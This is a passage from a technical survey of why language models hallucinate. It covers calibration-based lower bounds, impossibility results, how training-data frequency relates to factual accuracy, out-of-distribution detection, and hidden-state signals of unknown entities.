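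The factor of two comes from how the classifier can fail. If it accepts a wrong answer, the model must give that answer a probability of at least $1/K$. The same answer makes up at most $1/(2K)$ of the test for that question, so it adds at least twice as much to the generation errors as to the classification errors. If the classifier rejects right answers, the source must put a good deal of probability on answers below the threshold, and a calibrated model puts about as much there. But right answers below the threshold have a total probability of at most $k/K$ under the model, since there are at most $k$ of them and each has at most $1/K$. The rest goes to wrong answers.

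Next-token training encourages calibration, so it tends to make $\delta$ small. Imagine multiplying all the probabilities above the threshold by a factor $s$ and rescaling so that they still add up to one. Kalai and colleagues show that

$$\delta = \left|\frac{d}{ds}\,\text{loss}\right|_{s=1}$$

A network flexible enough to make this adjustment can therefore lower its loss further unless $\delta$ is zero.

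Birthdays make a good test of the formula. Suppose a model faces only questions about people whose birthdays its corpus never gives, and that 2% of answers to such questions in the source are "I don't know". Each question has 364 wrong dates and two valid answers, the right date and the admission of ignorance. The threshold is therefore 1/364, and the correction $k/K$ is 2/364, or about 0.005. Three possible models compare as follows:

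| What the model does | Classifier error | δ | Guaranteed minimum of false answers | Actual share of false answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstains 2% of the time and spreads the rest evenly over 365 dates | 0.49 | 0 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Abstains 2% of the time and gives one arbitrary date a probability of 0.90 | 0.49 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.98 |
| Always answers "I don't know" | 0.49 | 0.98 | None | 0 |

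For the calibrated model in the first row, each date has a probability just below the threshold, so the classifier rejects every date, including the right one. It misjudges 98% of the valid half of the test, which gives an error of 0.49. With that error, the formula gives almost exactly the true rate of false answers. The models in the other two rows are badly calibrated, so the formula guarantees little. One never errs, and the other errs as often as the calibrated model. Poor calibration is necessary for avoiding these errors, but it isn't enough.

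For a whole corpus of arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues combine the inequality with the Good–Turing estimate. They assume that each question's correct answer is random and independent of all the others. They count a question as a singleton if the $N$ training examples answer it exactly once, ignoring any examples that abstain. With a probability of at least 99%,

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{singleton rate} - \frac{2}{K} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

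With a billion examples, a singleton rate of 20% and perfect calibration, a model must give false birthdays in at least 19% of its answers. With a million examples, the third term is much larger, so the guaranteed minimum falls to just under 8%. As before, a simple method comes close to the minimum. It memorises the answers it has seen, abstains on unseen questions exactly as often as the source does, and otherwise guesses.

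These percentages apply if questions come up as often as they do in the training data. Kalai and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic and say that error rates may be higher without it. The rates could also be lower, for example if users ask mostly about celebrities.

### Errors that singletons do not explain

Invented references were among the first hallucinations to attract wide attention, but the singleton rate does not predict them. Authors want people to notice their work, so even an uncited paper's title usually appears several times, on a CV, an institutional web page and various indexes. Kalai and Vempala conclude that there is no statistical reason for a calibrated model to invent references, except perhaps for papers published in the last day or so. They suspect limited capacity instead, since the weights also have to hold a great deal of other information. If they are right,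 a database of titles compiled from the training data alone would help, even though it would add no new information.

Letter counting is another example. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered that "DEEPSEEK" contains two or three Ds, although it contains one. Kalai and colleagues point out that the letters are hard to count because the model receives the word as chunks such as "EEP" and "SEE". DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spells the word letter by letter and gets the count right.

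The inequality for classifiers still covers such failures. If no setting of a network's weights would let it classify some type of answer well, the network must generate errors of that type at least twice as often as its best possible classifier makes mistakes, apart from the corrections. The choice of architecture can therefore affect this bound, whereas the singleton bound is the same for every architecture.

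### Giving up calibration

Kalai and Vempala write that their result should not be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable, despite the title of their paper. They expect developers to reduce it through post-training, which would make models somewhat less calibrated. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that would never hallucinate. It answers a fixed set of questions from a database, uses a calculator for well-formed sums, and responds to everything else with "I don't know". The system is badly calibrated as a predictor of text because people who write about other subjects do not always say "I don't know".

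Calibration in this sense means matching how often each kind of statement appears in the corpus, which differs from being honest about uncertainty. A model that declines to answer whenever it is unsure loses that match, but it may still accurately estimate its own chances of being right, which is what a user would want. Whether post-training teaches models to decline at the right moments depends partly on how developers score their answers.

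The paper *Innovation* (2026) asks what a model has to give up. It defines innovation as putting probability on statements that are not in the training data. Under the assumptions that false statements greatly outnumber true ones and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, it proves the following chain:

$$\text{calibration and a large missing mass} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{innovation} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{hallucination, with high probability}$$

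The paper assumes that the training data are true, so a model that hallucinates must also innovate. The paper therefore calls innovation an "almost characterization" of hallucination.

The second step is easy to verify on average. If at most $K_F$ statements are true, each unseen statement is true with a probability of at most $K_F/|U|$. The expected hallucination rate is then at least

$$g(U)\left(1 - \frac{K_F}{|U|}\right)$$

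where $g(U)$ is the probability that the model says something new. If one unseen statement in a million is true, a model that produces a thousand new statements should expect 0.001 of them to be correct. The size of the training corpus does not appear in this formula. In one of Kalai and Vempala's own bounds, which does not assume that unseen facts have equal expected frequencies, a correction term grows with the corpus until the bound guarantees nothing. That left open the hope that enough data might cure the problem, and *Innovation* shows that it cannot while a model continues to make new statements of this kind.

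This explains the difference between the two badly calibrated models in the birthday table. The confident guesser outputs dates that were not in its training data, while the model that always abstains outputs no new dates. But the result depends heavily on the assumption that unseen statements are equally likely to be true. For example, a model that correctly multiplies two numbers for the first time produces a new statement without hallucinating.

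Miranda Muqing Miao and Michael Kearns tested the theory in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (first released in 2025). They trained simple word-sequence models and small transformers on artificial facts and varied how many of the facts appeared only once. Hallucination rose with the singleton rate, and Kalai and colleagues say the study largely corroborates the predicted relationship. Miao and Kearns also deliberately damaged calibration by repeating as little as 5% of the training data, which reduced hallucination by up to 40%. This supports the role of calibration in the bound. In artificial data, however, each fact has one standard wording and researchers know every true statement. Neither is true of a web corpus, where Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that their kind of calibration may be impractical to measure.

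### Broader proofs of inevitability

Other researchers have argued, without assuming calibration, that hallucination is inevitable. The best-known proof is the 2024 result in computability theory to which Suzuki and colleagues replied, *Hallucination is Inevitable* by Ziwei Xu, Sanjay Jain and Mohan Kankanhalli. They treat a model as any computable procedure that answers questions, and the world as a function that gives the correct answer to each question. Using diagonalisation, they construct a world in which a given model makes infinitely many errors. They list the questions and the successive versions of the model as it trains, then define the correct answer to each question as something other than what the corresponding version would say.

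The proof fixes the model first and then constructs a world in which that model fails. So it does not show that any model must fail in our world on the questions people ask, and it gives no error rate. Because it counts abstention as an error, it is consistent with Kalai and colleagues' example of a system that never hallucinates.

Michał Karpowicz's 2025 paper, *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, describes the production of an answer as an auction in which parts of a network, each with partial knowledge, compete to influence the response. He argues that no such process can always be truthful while also adding no information that the network lacks, revealing all the relevant knowledge and giving the best possible answer. Even if the proof is right, it does not determine which of the four must fail, so a model could remain truthful by leaving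 out some relevant knowledge.

Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan proved in 2024 that a system that sees only valid examples of an unknown language can eventually learn to produce new valid ones. Alkis Kalavasis, Anay Mehrotra and Grigoris Velegkas later found that, for many classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its examples must either produce some invalid strings or fail to cover the full range of valid ones.

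| Result | Which models | Which worlds | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalai and Vempala | Any training method | Almost all random worlds of arbitrary facts | A minimum hallucination rate, less miscalibration |
| Kalai and colleagues, on classifiers | Every model | Any error-free source | At least twice the classifier's error, less corrections |
| Ziwei Xu and colleagues | Every computable model | One designed to defeat that model | Infinitely many errors, at no stated rate |
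| Karpowicz | Any process of the kind he describes | No particular world | Four desirable properties cannot all hold |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Models that generalise from valid examples | Many classes of languages | Invalid output or incomplete coverage |

Only the first two results give a number to compare with a model's behaviour, and in both cases that number can be zero for a model that abstains. None of the five results proves that a transformer lacks an internal sign of missing facts.

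### The same gap contains discoveries

The missing mass of a scientific corpus includes results that nobody has published yet. A model can propose one only by giving probability to a statement it has never seen, which is also how it makes up a person's birthday. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) extends the Kalai–Vempala framework to cover such discoveries. The framework's original assumptions leave almost no room for discoveries because every unseen statement is equally unlikely to be true.

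In the extended version, some unseen statements belong to a "frontier" of reasonable conjectures. Given the training data, each of these is true with a probability between $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The remaining unseen statements are arbitrary, like the lunches. Let $\gamma$ be the average probability that a frontier statement is true, weighted by how often the model produces each one. The discovery–hallucination exchange rate is then

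$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} \;\le\; \frac{\text{expected discoveries}}{\text{expected frontier hallucinations}} = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} \;\le\; \frac{\beta}{1-\beta}$$

If $\gamma$ is 0.5, the model makes one discovery per hallucination, and if it is 0.2, it makes one discovery for every four hallucinations. In a field where $\gamma$ is 0.9, the model makes nine discoveries per hallucination, but most of them would be small steps from what is already known. The equation in the middle is close to a definition, since any conjecture that is not true is false. The upper limit is the substantive claim. If the data leave a conjecture uncertain, no way of training on the same data can remove that uncertainty.

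The singleton rate then limits the total. Let $\rho$ be the share of the model's unseen statements that fall outside the frontier. Leaving out the small corrections for sample size and for the number of false statements, the probability that the model produces a discovery satisfies

$$\alpha(1-\rho)(\text{singleton rate} - \text{miscalibration}) \;\le\; \text{discovery} \;\le\; \beta(\text{singleton rate} + \text{miscalibration})$$

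For example, if a calibrated model has a singleton rate of 0.3, its conjectures are true with a probability between 0.1 and 0.4, and half of the unseen statements are outside the frontier, then between 1.5% and 12% of its statements should be discoveries.

To test this, Uzunoglu and colleagues trained two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-3-12b-it, on sets of materials. The models received the chemical elements in a compound, its desired properties and a description of its crystal structure with the composition removed, and had to name the exact formula. All the training materials came from a public database as it stood in November 2024, and the test used formulas that first appeared in its September 2025 version. The researchers varied the share of training examples whose combination of elements occurred only once. These are the shares of test formulas that gpt-oss-20b found within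 16 attempts:

| Singleton rate in training | With the structure description | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.3% | 13.9% |
| 0.5 | 22.5% | 15.3% |
| 1 | 27.8% | 20.6% |

Most of the gain came in the upper half of the range. Removing the structure description lowered the scores but barely changed the gain, which was 6.7 percentage points compared with 6.5.

The genomics task was to find a single edit to a 200-base DNA sequence that would produce a specified level of activity in three types of human cell. A sequence counted as a singleton if it overlapped no other training example by more than 150 bases. The first stage of training used 20,000 examples and the second used 4,000, with singleton rates from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Both models recovered the exact edit steadily more often as the singleton rate rose, after both stages and with either one attempt or 16.

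More singletons also brought more hallucinations. On materials from the same 2024 database held back from training, discoveries and false formulas increased together, as the exchange rate predicts. Calibration also mattered. When gpt-oss-20b was trained on the second-stage examples three or five times instead of once, its calibration error grew with the singleton rate and the advantage of having more singletons disappeared.

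To test whether singletons helped only by making training sets more varied, the researchers built sets of 10,000 examples that all covered the same 5,000 combinations of elements, and varied the singleton rate from 0 to 0.4. Discovery still increased with the singleton rate. But models trained only on genomics did poorly on materials at every singleton rate, so singletons in one science did not improve discovery in general.

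The experiments fit the theory less closely than the bounds suggest. In the theorems, a singleton is a statement that occurs once, but in the materials data it is a combination of elements that occurs once, so two different compounds of iron and oxygen count as a repetition. The theorems also treat the training set as a random sample from a fixed source, whereas the researchers chose the singleton rate themselves. The results show that training on rarely repeated combinations helps a model with unfamiliar ones, which is useful even if the missing mass doesn't fully explain it. Uzunoglu and colleagues acknowledge that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are hard to estimate, so nobody can yet calculate the exchange rate for a real field of science in advance.

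## How training density relates to factual accuracy

The singleton bound concerns facts that a corpus leaves out. Most questions people ask are about facts it does contain, anywhere from once to thousands of times. If Ackermann and Emanuilov are right, a model should become less reliable as this coverage gets thinner. To test that, researchers need to measure coverage, but the three measures in common use often give different results.

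### Three measures of density

Corpus frequency is the number of times a fact, an entity or a particular name for that entity occurs in the training text. Likelihood is the probability that a trained model assigns to a text, often averaged per token. Distance is how far a text's hidden state is from those of the training texts. Anyone with the corpus can count frequency without running a model, but likelihood and distance depend on the model.

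Three statements illustrate how the measures come apart. The entries are what one would expect of a large model, not measurements.

| Statement | Corpus frequency | Likelihood | Distance from training text | True? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smashing a mirror brings seven years of bad luck | High | High | Small | No |
| 48,317 + 26,054 = 74,371 | Probably zero | Low for the question, high for the answer | Small, because other sums are nearby | Yes |
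| An invented chemist "was born in Leeds and studied in Manchester" | Zero | High for most of the words | Small, because other biographies are nearby | No |

No model can predict which two numbers a stranger will add, so the question in the second row has a low likelihood. But a model that has learned addition assigns a high probability to the right answer, given the question. A question's low likelihood is therefore weak evidence about whether the model can answer it.

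The term "long-tail knowledge" blurs such differences. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) applies it to low-frequency, domain-specific, cultural and temporal knowledge, but only the first category is defined by how often the knowledge appears in training data.

### Counting facts in the training text

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, compared models' accuracy on trivia questions with the number of relevant documents in their training data. For the question of where the poet Dante was born, for example, they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence, using software that matches names to encyclopedia entries. In a sample of 300 documents found this way, a third contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained part of the information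 needed. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about ten such documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000.

Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, used a measure that is easier to obtain, the number of monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, GPT-3 scored 19%, only slightly more than the 16% scored by a much smaller open model with 20 billion parameters.

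Page views are only a rough guide to what a model has read, and more recent studies count facts in fully open corpora. *From Data to Knowledge* (Christoph, Ploner et al., 2025) trained eight small models on Wikipedia and counted the sentences that contain both the subject and the answer. *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan et al., 2025) also trained on Wikipedia, but divided it into chunks and included indirect mentions, so that "the team" can count as a mention of the Buffalo Bills. *NanoKnow* (Gu, Jedidi and Lin, 2026) studied nanochat, a family of small models trained on educational web pages. It searched the corpus for documents containing the answer and used another language model to discard coincidental matches, such as a page that mentions Rihanna but doesn't answer the question.

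| Study | What it counted | Model size | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christoph and colleagues | Sentences with subject and answer | 172 to 432 million | 26–33% on facts with fewer than 1,024 sentences, 79–89% on the rest |
| Gottesman and colleagues | Chunks that mention subject and answer | 170 million to 1 billion | 7.4% on all questions, 66% where the two often occur together |
| Gu and colleagues | Documents that answer the question | 561 million to 2.2 billion | More than twice as high with over 50 documents as with one to five, except in the smallest models |

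The percentages cannot be compared across rows, because Christoph and colleagues let their models choose among given answers, while the other studies required models to produce one. But the relationship between frequency and accuracy has the same direction in every study and in all four network designs that Christoph and colleagues tested. Two of those designs are not transformers, so the relationship is not specific to transformers.

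Gu and colleagues also tested questions for which they found no supporting document. A nanochat model with 1.9 billion parameters answered 0.8% of these questions exactly in one dataset and 1.5% in another, compared with 19.6% and 11.4% of questions with supporting documents. These results fit the expectation that a text predictor can't supply an arbitrary fact missing from its corpus.

### The fact, the subject and the name

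A subject can be common in a corpus while a particular fact about it is rare. Marie Curie, for example, is well covered, but the name of her landlord may appear in very few documents. Kandpal and colleagues found that when a question's subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents, neither the number of documents about the subject nor the number about the answer still predicted accuracy. Gottesman and colleagues likewise found that the number of chunks mentioning both subject and answer predicted accuracy better than page views or separate counts of each. Describing whole topics as dense or sparse is therefore misleading.

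A model may fail to recall even a well-covered fact when the question uses an unusual name for its subject. Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked 13 models the same questions using different names for each subject, taken from Wikipedia's redirect pages. Pythia-12B, an open research model, correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ, but answered "actor" when the question used his pseudonym, Jack Back. Changes in spelling or punctuation did much less damage than aliases and abbreviations.

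For models with open training data, one study compared how often the text mentions a person under any name with how often it uses the particular name in the question. The two counts rise and fall together, so the study measured each one's correlation with accuracy after controlling for the other. For Pythia-12B, the correlations were 0.14 for the person and 0.07 for the name. In the OLMo 2 family, the correlation for the person fell from 0.13 in the 1-billion-parameter model to 0.06 in the 32-billion-parameter model, and the correlation for the name rose from 0.05 to 0.08. The correlations are weak, and the two families do not show the same trend with size. But mentions of the person under other names did help, which they should not if a model stored facts separately under each name.

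### What a larger model gains

The studies seem to disagree about whether model size helps with rare facts. Gottesman and colleagues found that larger models did better on facts that appear in at least 100 chunks, but hardly better on rarer ones. Christoph and colleagues found nearly the opposite. With the Llama design, increasing the model from 208 to 360 million parameters raised accuracy on the less frequent facts from 29.1% to 32.7%, while accuracy on the most frequent ones fell from 88.7% to 85.4%.

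An S-shaped relationship between coverage and accuracy could produce both results. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and scored nearly 9,000 references for accuracy and relevance. For 16 models with between 1 and 405 billion parameters, the best-fitting curve was

$$\text{quality} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = 1.48\log_{10}P + 0.46\log_{10}S - 5.19$$

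where $P$ is the number of parameters in billions and $S$ is the number of scholarly works on the topic in a public index. The formula gives the following scores for the best- and worst-covered topics:

| Parameters | Climate change (about 1.2 million works) | School dropout prevention in rural areas (32 works) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 70 billion | 0.58 | 0.15 |
| 405 billion | 0.81 | 0.35 |

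Going from 8 to 70 billion parameters adds 0.32 on climate change but only 0.11 on school dropout. From 70 to 405 billion, the gains are 0.23 and 0.20. Extra size helps most in the middle of the curve and least at either end. The frequent facts in the study by Christoph and colleagues were probably near the top of the curve, and the rare facts in *LMEnt*, where models had to produce an answer rather than choose one, were probably near the bottom.

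In this fit, making a model ten times larger has the same effect as increasing a topic's coverage about 1,600 times. Larger models also recalled less-cited papers. The papers Llama 3.1 8B recalled correctly had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405B version. At the bottom of the curve, models reused templates. For example, eight of the nine political science references from the smallest Llama model were the same 1971 book with different years. Kalai and Vempala suspected that models invent references because of limited capacity, and these results support that explanation.

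Model size and topic together explain 60% of the variation in scores, leaving 40% unexplained. Scores differed by up to 0.23 between models with the same number of parameters but different training. The index is only a proxy for training data that Smith and colleagues could not inspect. The lead author co-founded the service that checked the references, although his co-authors separately tested the service against human judgements.

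Forecasts of the model size needed for rare facts are less reliable than the curve itself. Kandpal and colleagues estimated that a BLOOM model would need more than a quintillion parameters to match people on questions about rare facts. Smith and colleagues calculated that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on the school dropout topic, about 30 times as many as the largest model they tested. Both estimates extend a trend far beyond the data and assume the training recipe stays the same.

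### Whether frequency causes the accuracy

Kandpal and colleagues tested whether questions about rare facts are simply harder. Human readers who could see the supporting text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant training documents. The researchers then trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without the relevant documents for a sample of trivia questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many such documents but changed little on those that had few, because the first model had already gotten most of those wrong.

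That experiment compares training with and without certain documents. It doesn't vary how often the same fact appears, which is easier to do with invented facts. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained models on made-up biographies and reported in 2024 that a model could store about two bits of knowledge per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about one bit when each appeared 100 times. Only the number of repetitions differed between the two cases, so repetition must be what helps.

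Hoyeon Chang and colleagues, also in 2024, inserted passages of fictional facts into the training data of a real language model. Each exposure raised the probability of the inserted facts, and the gain then faded as training continued on other text. A fact that recurs often enough gains probability faster than it loses it, while a fact that appears once may fade before training ends. The singleton bound does not account for this forgetting.

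Models can also forget frequent facts. Gottesman and colleagues found that, between checkpoints, their largest model lost some facts that had appeared more than 1,000 times in training and learned some that had appeared fewer than ten times. The wording of the training text may also matter. For frequent facts, correct answers were correlated with text that explicitly named both the subject and the answer.

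The controlled experiments leave little doubt that models recall a fact better when it appears more often in the training data. They don't establish a number of appearances that is always enough, because that number depends on the model's size, the rest of the corpus and how the question is asked.

### Unfamiliar data with a high likelihood

A language model gives every text a probability, but research on image models suggests that a low probability can be a very unreliable sign that a text is unfamiliar. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick and colleagues (2018) trained several kinds of generative model on photographs of objects such as dogs, trucks and horses. The models gave a higher likelihood to photographs of house numbers, which were absent from their training data, than to the kind of photographs they were trained on. One of the models, PixelCNN, predicts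 an image pixel by pixel, much as a language model predicts a text token by token.

According to *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021), the reversal happens particularly when the new data are simpler than the training data. This is because the average loss, as in next-token training, is the entropy of the data plus a term for how badly the model fits them. A poor fit raises the loss on new data and so lowers their likelihood. But if the new data are very predictable, their low entropy can outweigh the poor fit and give them a higher likelihood than the training data.

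If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, which is about 3.5 billion times as probable as any particular sequence with 90 heads and 10 tails. Yet 100 heads turn up only about once in 38,000 attempts, because there are so many sequences with roughly 90 heads. An observer who judged sequences by likelihood would accept 100 heads as the most normal result.

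*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) proposes a test based on this difference. The test rejects new data if its likelihood is unusually high or unusually low compared with that of the training data. It would reject the 100 heads, and it detected several of the image sets that likelihood alone had failed to detect. But it can't detect unfamiliar data with an ordinary likelihood, so it may well miss a fluent biography of an invented person.

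Predictable text, like simple images, can get a high likelihood even when it is rare. For example, a language model can give a very high likelihood to a page that repeats one sentence 50 times, because each repetition makes the next easier to predict. Experiments with text suggest that likelihood responds more to style than to content. In 2021, Udit Arora, William Huang and He He compared 14 pairs of English datasets and found that likelihood was better than a classifier's confidence at detecting a change in background features, such as genre, but worse at detecting a change in meaning.

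Likelihood is a better guide to accuracy when the texts being compared are similar in length and format. *In Search of the Long-Tail* (2023) compares such statements and defines the long tail as those to which a model assigns a low likelihood. GPT-4's ability to spot incorrect statements was 21% lower in the long tail than among likelier statements. Matching length and format removes much of the advantage that simple text has in likelihood. Users' questions vary in both, so a single likelihood cut-off would reject many unusual but answerable questions and accept many smoothly worded ones that the model can't answer.

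### Distance from known examples

Distance-based detectors ignore the probability of a text and look at where its hidden state lies. They begin with a collection of hidden states from familiar texts. If these have mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the Mahalanobis distance of a new hidden state $h$ is

$$d_M(h) = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}$$

Mahalanobis distance measures how far a point is from the mean, in units of the usual spread in each direction. Suppose that familiar states have a standard deviation of 10 along one axis and 1 along another, with no correlation between them. A point 8 units from the mean along the first axis has a distance of only 0.8, while a point 8 units away along the second has a distance of 8 and looks very unusual.

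A nearest-neighbour detector instead uses the distance to the $k$-th closest familiar state $h_{(k)}$:

$$d_k(h) = \lVert h - h_{(k)} \rVert$$

Mahalanobis distance and nearest-neighbour distance can disagree. If familiar states form two tight clusters at −10 and +10, a new state at 0 lies exactly at the mean, so its Mahalanobis distance is zero even though no familiar state is near it. Its nearest-neighbour distance is about 10, which marks it as unfamiliar. Mahalanobis detectors can avoid this failure by using a separate mean for each category, but ordinary text has no fixed list of categories.

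These methods can work very well when the unfamiliar data are very different from the training data. Kimin Lee and colleagues reported in 2018 that a Mahalanobis detector separated the object photographs from the house numbers with an AUROC of about 0.99, where likelihood had failed. The task gets much harder when the new categories resemble the old ones. For text, Jie Ren and colleagues found in 2022 that likelihood detected unfamiliar inputs poorly in summarisation and translation, and that a distance between hidden states worked considerably better. Their method subtracts the distance to a broad background collection, which reduces the influence of features that all texts share.

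A high AUROC in such a test means that the detector can separate two datasets, not that it can separate right answers from wrong ones. The question "When was Marie Curie born?" and the same question about an invented chemist have the same form and topic, so their hidden states may be close together overall but differ in the few directions that reflect familiarity. A general distance measure can miss this difference, so researchers also train probes specifically for familiarity. The opposite error is also possible, since an easy sum in an unusual format may lie far from familiar text even though the model can solve it.

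Distance is even less useful for judging an answer after the model has written it, because a false answer on the right topic lies close to a true one. On TruthfulQA, the similarity measure mentioned earlier did worse than chance at identifying the true answers.

### A trace of frequency in the hidden states

Although likelihood and distance are imperfect substitutes for corpus frequency, frequency does leave a trace inside the network. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied how models complete facts such as "Miles Davis plays the trumpet". For each kind of fact they looked for one matrix $W$ and one vector $b$ such that

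$$o \approx W s + b$$

where $s$ is a middle-layer hidden state for the subject and $o$ is the final hidden state from which the model predicts the answer. When this works, a single simple formula stands in for many layers of computation, for Miles Davis and Cat Stevens alike.

To test the formula, they used it to edit the hidden state for one subject and checked whether the model then gave another subject's answer, such as "guitar" instead of "trumpet". The success rate of these edits had a correlation of 0.82 with how often subjects and answers occurred together in training. The edits worked almost perfectly once the average number of joint occurrences passed a threshold:

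| Model | Parameters | Joint occurrences needed |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 7 billion | About 1,000 |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | About 2,000 |
| OLMo-1B | 1 billion | About 4,000 |

It didn't matter whether the model reached the threshold early or late in training. Three models are too few to determine the effect of model size.

The researchers then tried to use the model to estimate how often an answer term appeared in the corpus. Using measures of how well the linear formula worked, they came within a factor of ten about 70% of the time. Estimates based on the model's accuracy and the probability it gave to the correct answer were little better than guessing. A method fitted to OLMo also worked on GPT-J, where its estimates were within a factor of ten for 65% of terms, compared with 42% using probabilities and accuracy. For the mother of the actor Will Smith, the estimate was 59 occurrences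 and the true number was 48.

Other estimates were far off. The method predicted about 975,000 occurrences for the constellation Boötes, which had 2,817. For Princess Diana, it estimated 5,826 occurrences when the subject was Prince William and 131 when it was Prince Harry, but the true count was 27,094. The method was also barely better than a simple average at predicting how often a subject and its answer occur together, the count that best predicts accuracy.

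These results weaken the premise that nothing inside a model reflects how dense its training data was, but less than they first appear to. The method relies on the correct answer and on experiments with several examples of the same relation, and a model answering one question has neither. The results therefore don't provide a signal the model could use to decide whether to answer.

### Where density predicts reliability

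Frequency matters most for arbitrary facts, which a model can learn only through exposure. Mallen and colleagues found that models answered questions about a person's occupation or a film's director more accurately when the subject was more popular, and that this trend was stronger for large models. Accuracy on questions about the country of a person or place was high regardless of popularity. A name often indicates the country, so a model can guess correctly even if the subject rarely appeared in its training data.

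Clues of this kind don't explain every exception. OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars after seeing a few examples, although a star and its constellation appeared together only about 21 times on average in its training data. Merullo and colleagues don't know how it does this. The linear formula worked for only 44% of these cases, so the model may still have a fact when the formula doesn't work.

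Frequency can also cause errors. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained small models to answer questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. Early in training, the models tended to choose the country that appeared more often in the training text, in this case France. This tendency nearly disappeared when the researchers made all countries about equally frequent in the text, so the uneven frequencies had caused it.

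OLMo 2 32B, which was trained only on natural text, showed the same early habit. At the first available checkpoint, frequency was the best predictor of its choices in 15 of 18 versions of the task. These included eight of the nine versions where the correct answer was the smaller value, in which the more frequent choice is usually wrong. By the end of training, the large model had learned to compare the areas of countries correctly. The small models kept some of the bias towards the better-known country.

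Training density matters less when the answer is in the prompt. When Kandpal and colleagues gave models a paragraph containing the answer, accuracy was highest on the questions with the fewest relevant training documents. The nanochat models still did somewhat better on facts that appeared often in their training data, but the difference was smaller than without the text.

Even for arbitrary facts, the number of supporting sentences in the training data is a crude guide to whether a single answer can be trusted. Suppose a developer let the 360-million-parameter Llama model of Christoph and colleagues answer only questions about facts with at least 1,024 supporting sentences. About 15% of its answers would still be wrong, and the rule would block all the other questions, even though the model chooses the right answer to about a third of them. A better rule would have to distinguish between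 two equally rare facts when the model has learned only one of them.

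## Whether a model can tell that it has no facts about something

Document counts cannot show which of two equally rare facts a model has learned, but the model's hidden states might. Ackermann and Emanuilov disagree. Their fifth premise is that nothing inside a transformer indicates that it has left the dense region of its training data. Whether they are right depends on how a fact is missing, and it can be missing in at least four ways.

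| What is missing | Example | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The model never learned the fact | The birthplace of a real footballer in a village league | A sign that the model can recall nothing about him |
| The thing does not exist | The career of "Roman Lewandowicz", an invented Polish athlete | Knowledge that there is no such athlete |
| The question has no answer | The last digit of π | Knowledge about π |
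| A supplied text lacks an item | A skipped line in a recited poem | Comparison with the original |

A model without search may have trouble telling the footballer from Lewandowicz, since both names are unfamiliar. But π is very familiar, so a signal of unfamiliarity would not warn the model that π has no last digit. Training coverage hardly matters when the prompt contains both the poem and the recitation. The premise could therefore be false for some kinds of absence and true for others.

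### Directions for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for signs of missing facts in two of Google's Gemma 2 models, whose weights can be downloaded. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. "Known" therefore means that the model can recall facts about the entity, not that the entity exists.

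To search the hidden states, the researchers used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild each hidden state $x$ from a few directions chosen out of a very large stock:

$$x \approx \sum_j a_j(x)\, d_j + b$$

Here $d_j$ is a direction, $a_j(x)$ is how active it is, and $b$ is a constant vector. Training penalises the number of active directions, so most of the $a_j$ are zero for any one hidden state, and many directions end up with a recognisable meaning.

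For each direction, the researchers took the share of known entities for which it was active at the last token of the name, and subtracted the same share for unknown entities:

$$s_j = f_j^{\text{known}} - f_j^{\text{unknown}}$$

A direction that is active for 95% of known players and 5% of unknown ones scores 0.90. The researchers ranked directions by their lowest score across players, films, cities and songs, to find those that work for every type of entity. The best "known entity" direction was active for LeBron James, San Francisco and "Yellow Submarine". The best "unknown entity" direction, which they found by reversing the subtraction, was active for a player called Wilson Brown, for "Turquoise Submarine" and for the misspelled "Michael Joordan".

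The autoencoders were trained on the base models, so next-token training alone had produced this distinction. This is probably because, as in the example of the two birthdays, the best predictions differ after a familiar name and an unfamiliar one, so a model that treated both alike would have a higher loss.

The researchers then changed the hidden states of the chat models by adding a multiple of one direction:

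$$x \leftarrow x + \alpha\, d_j$$

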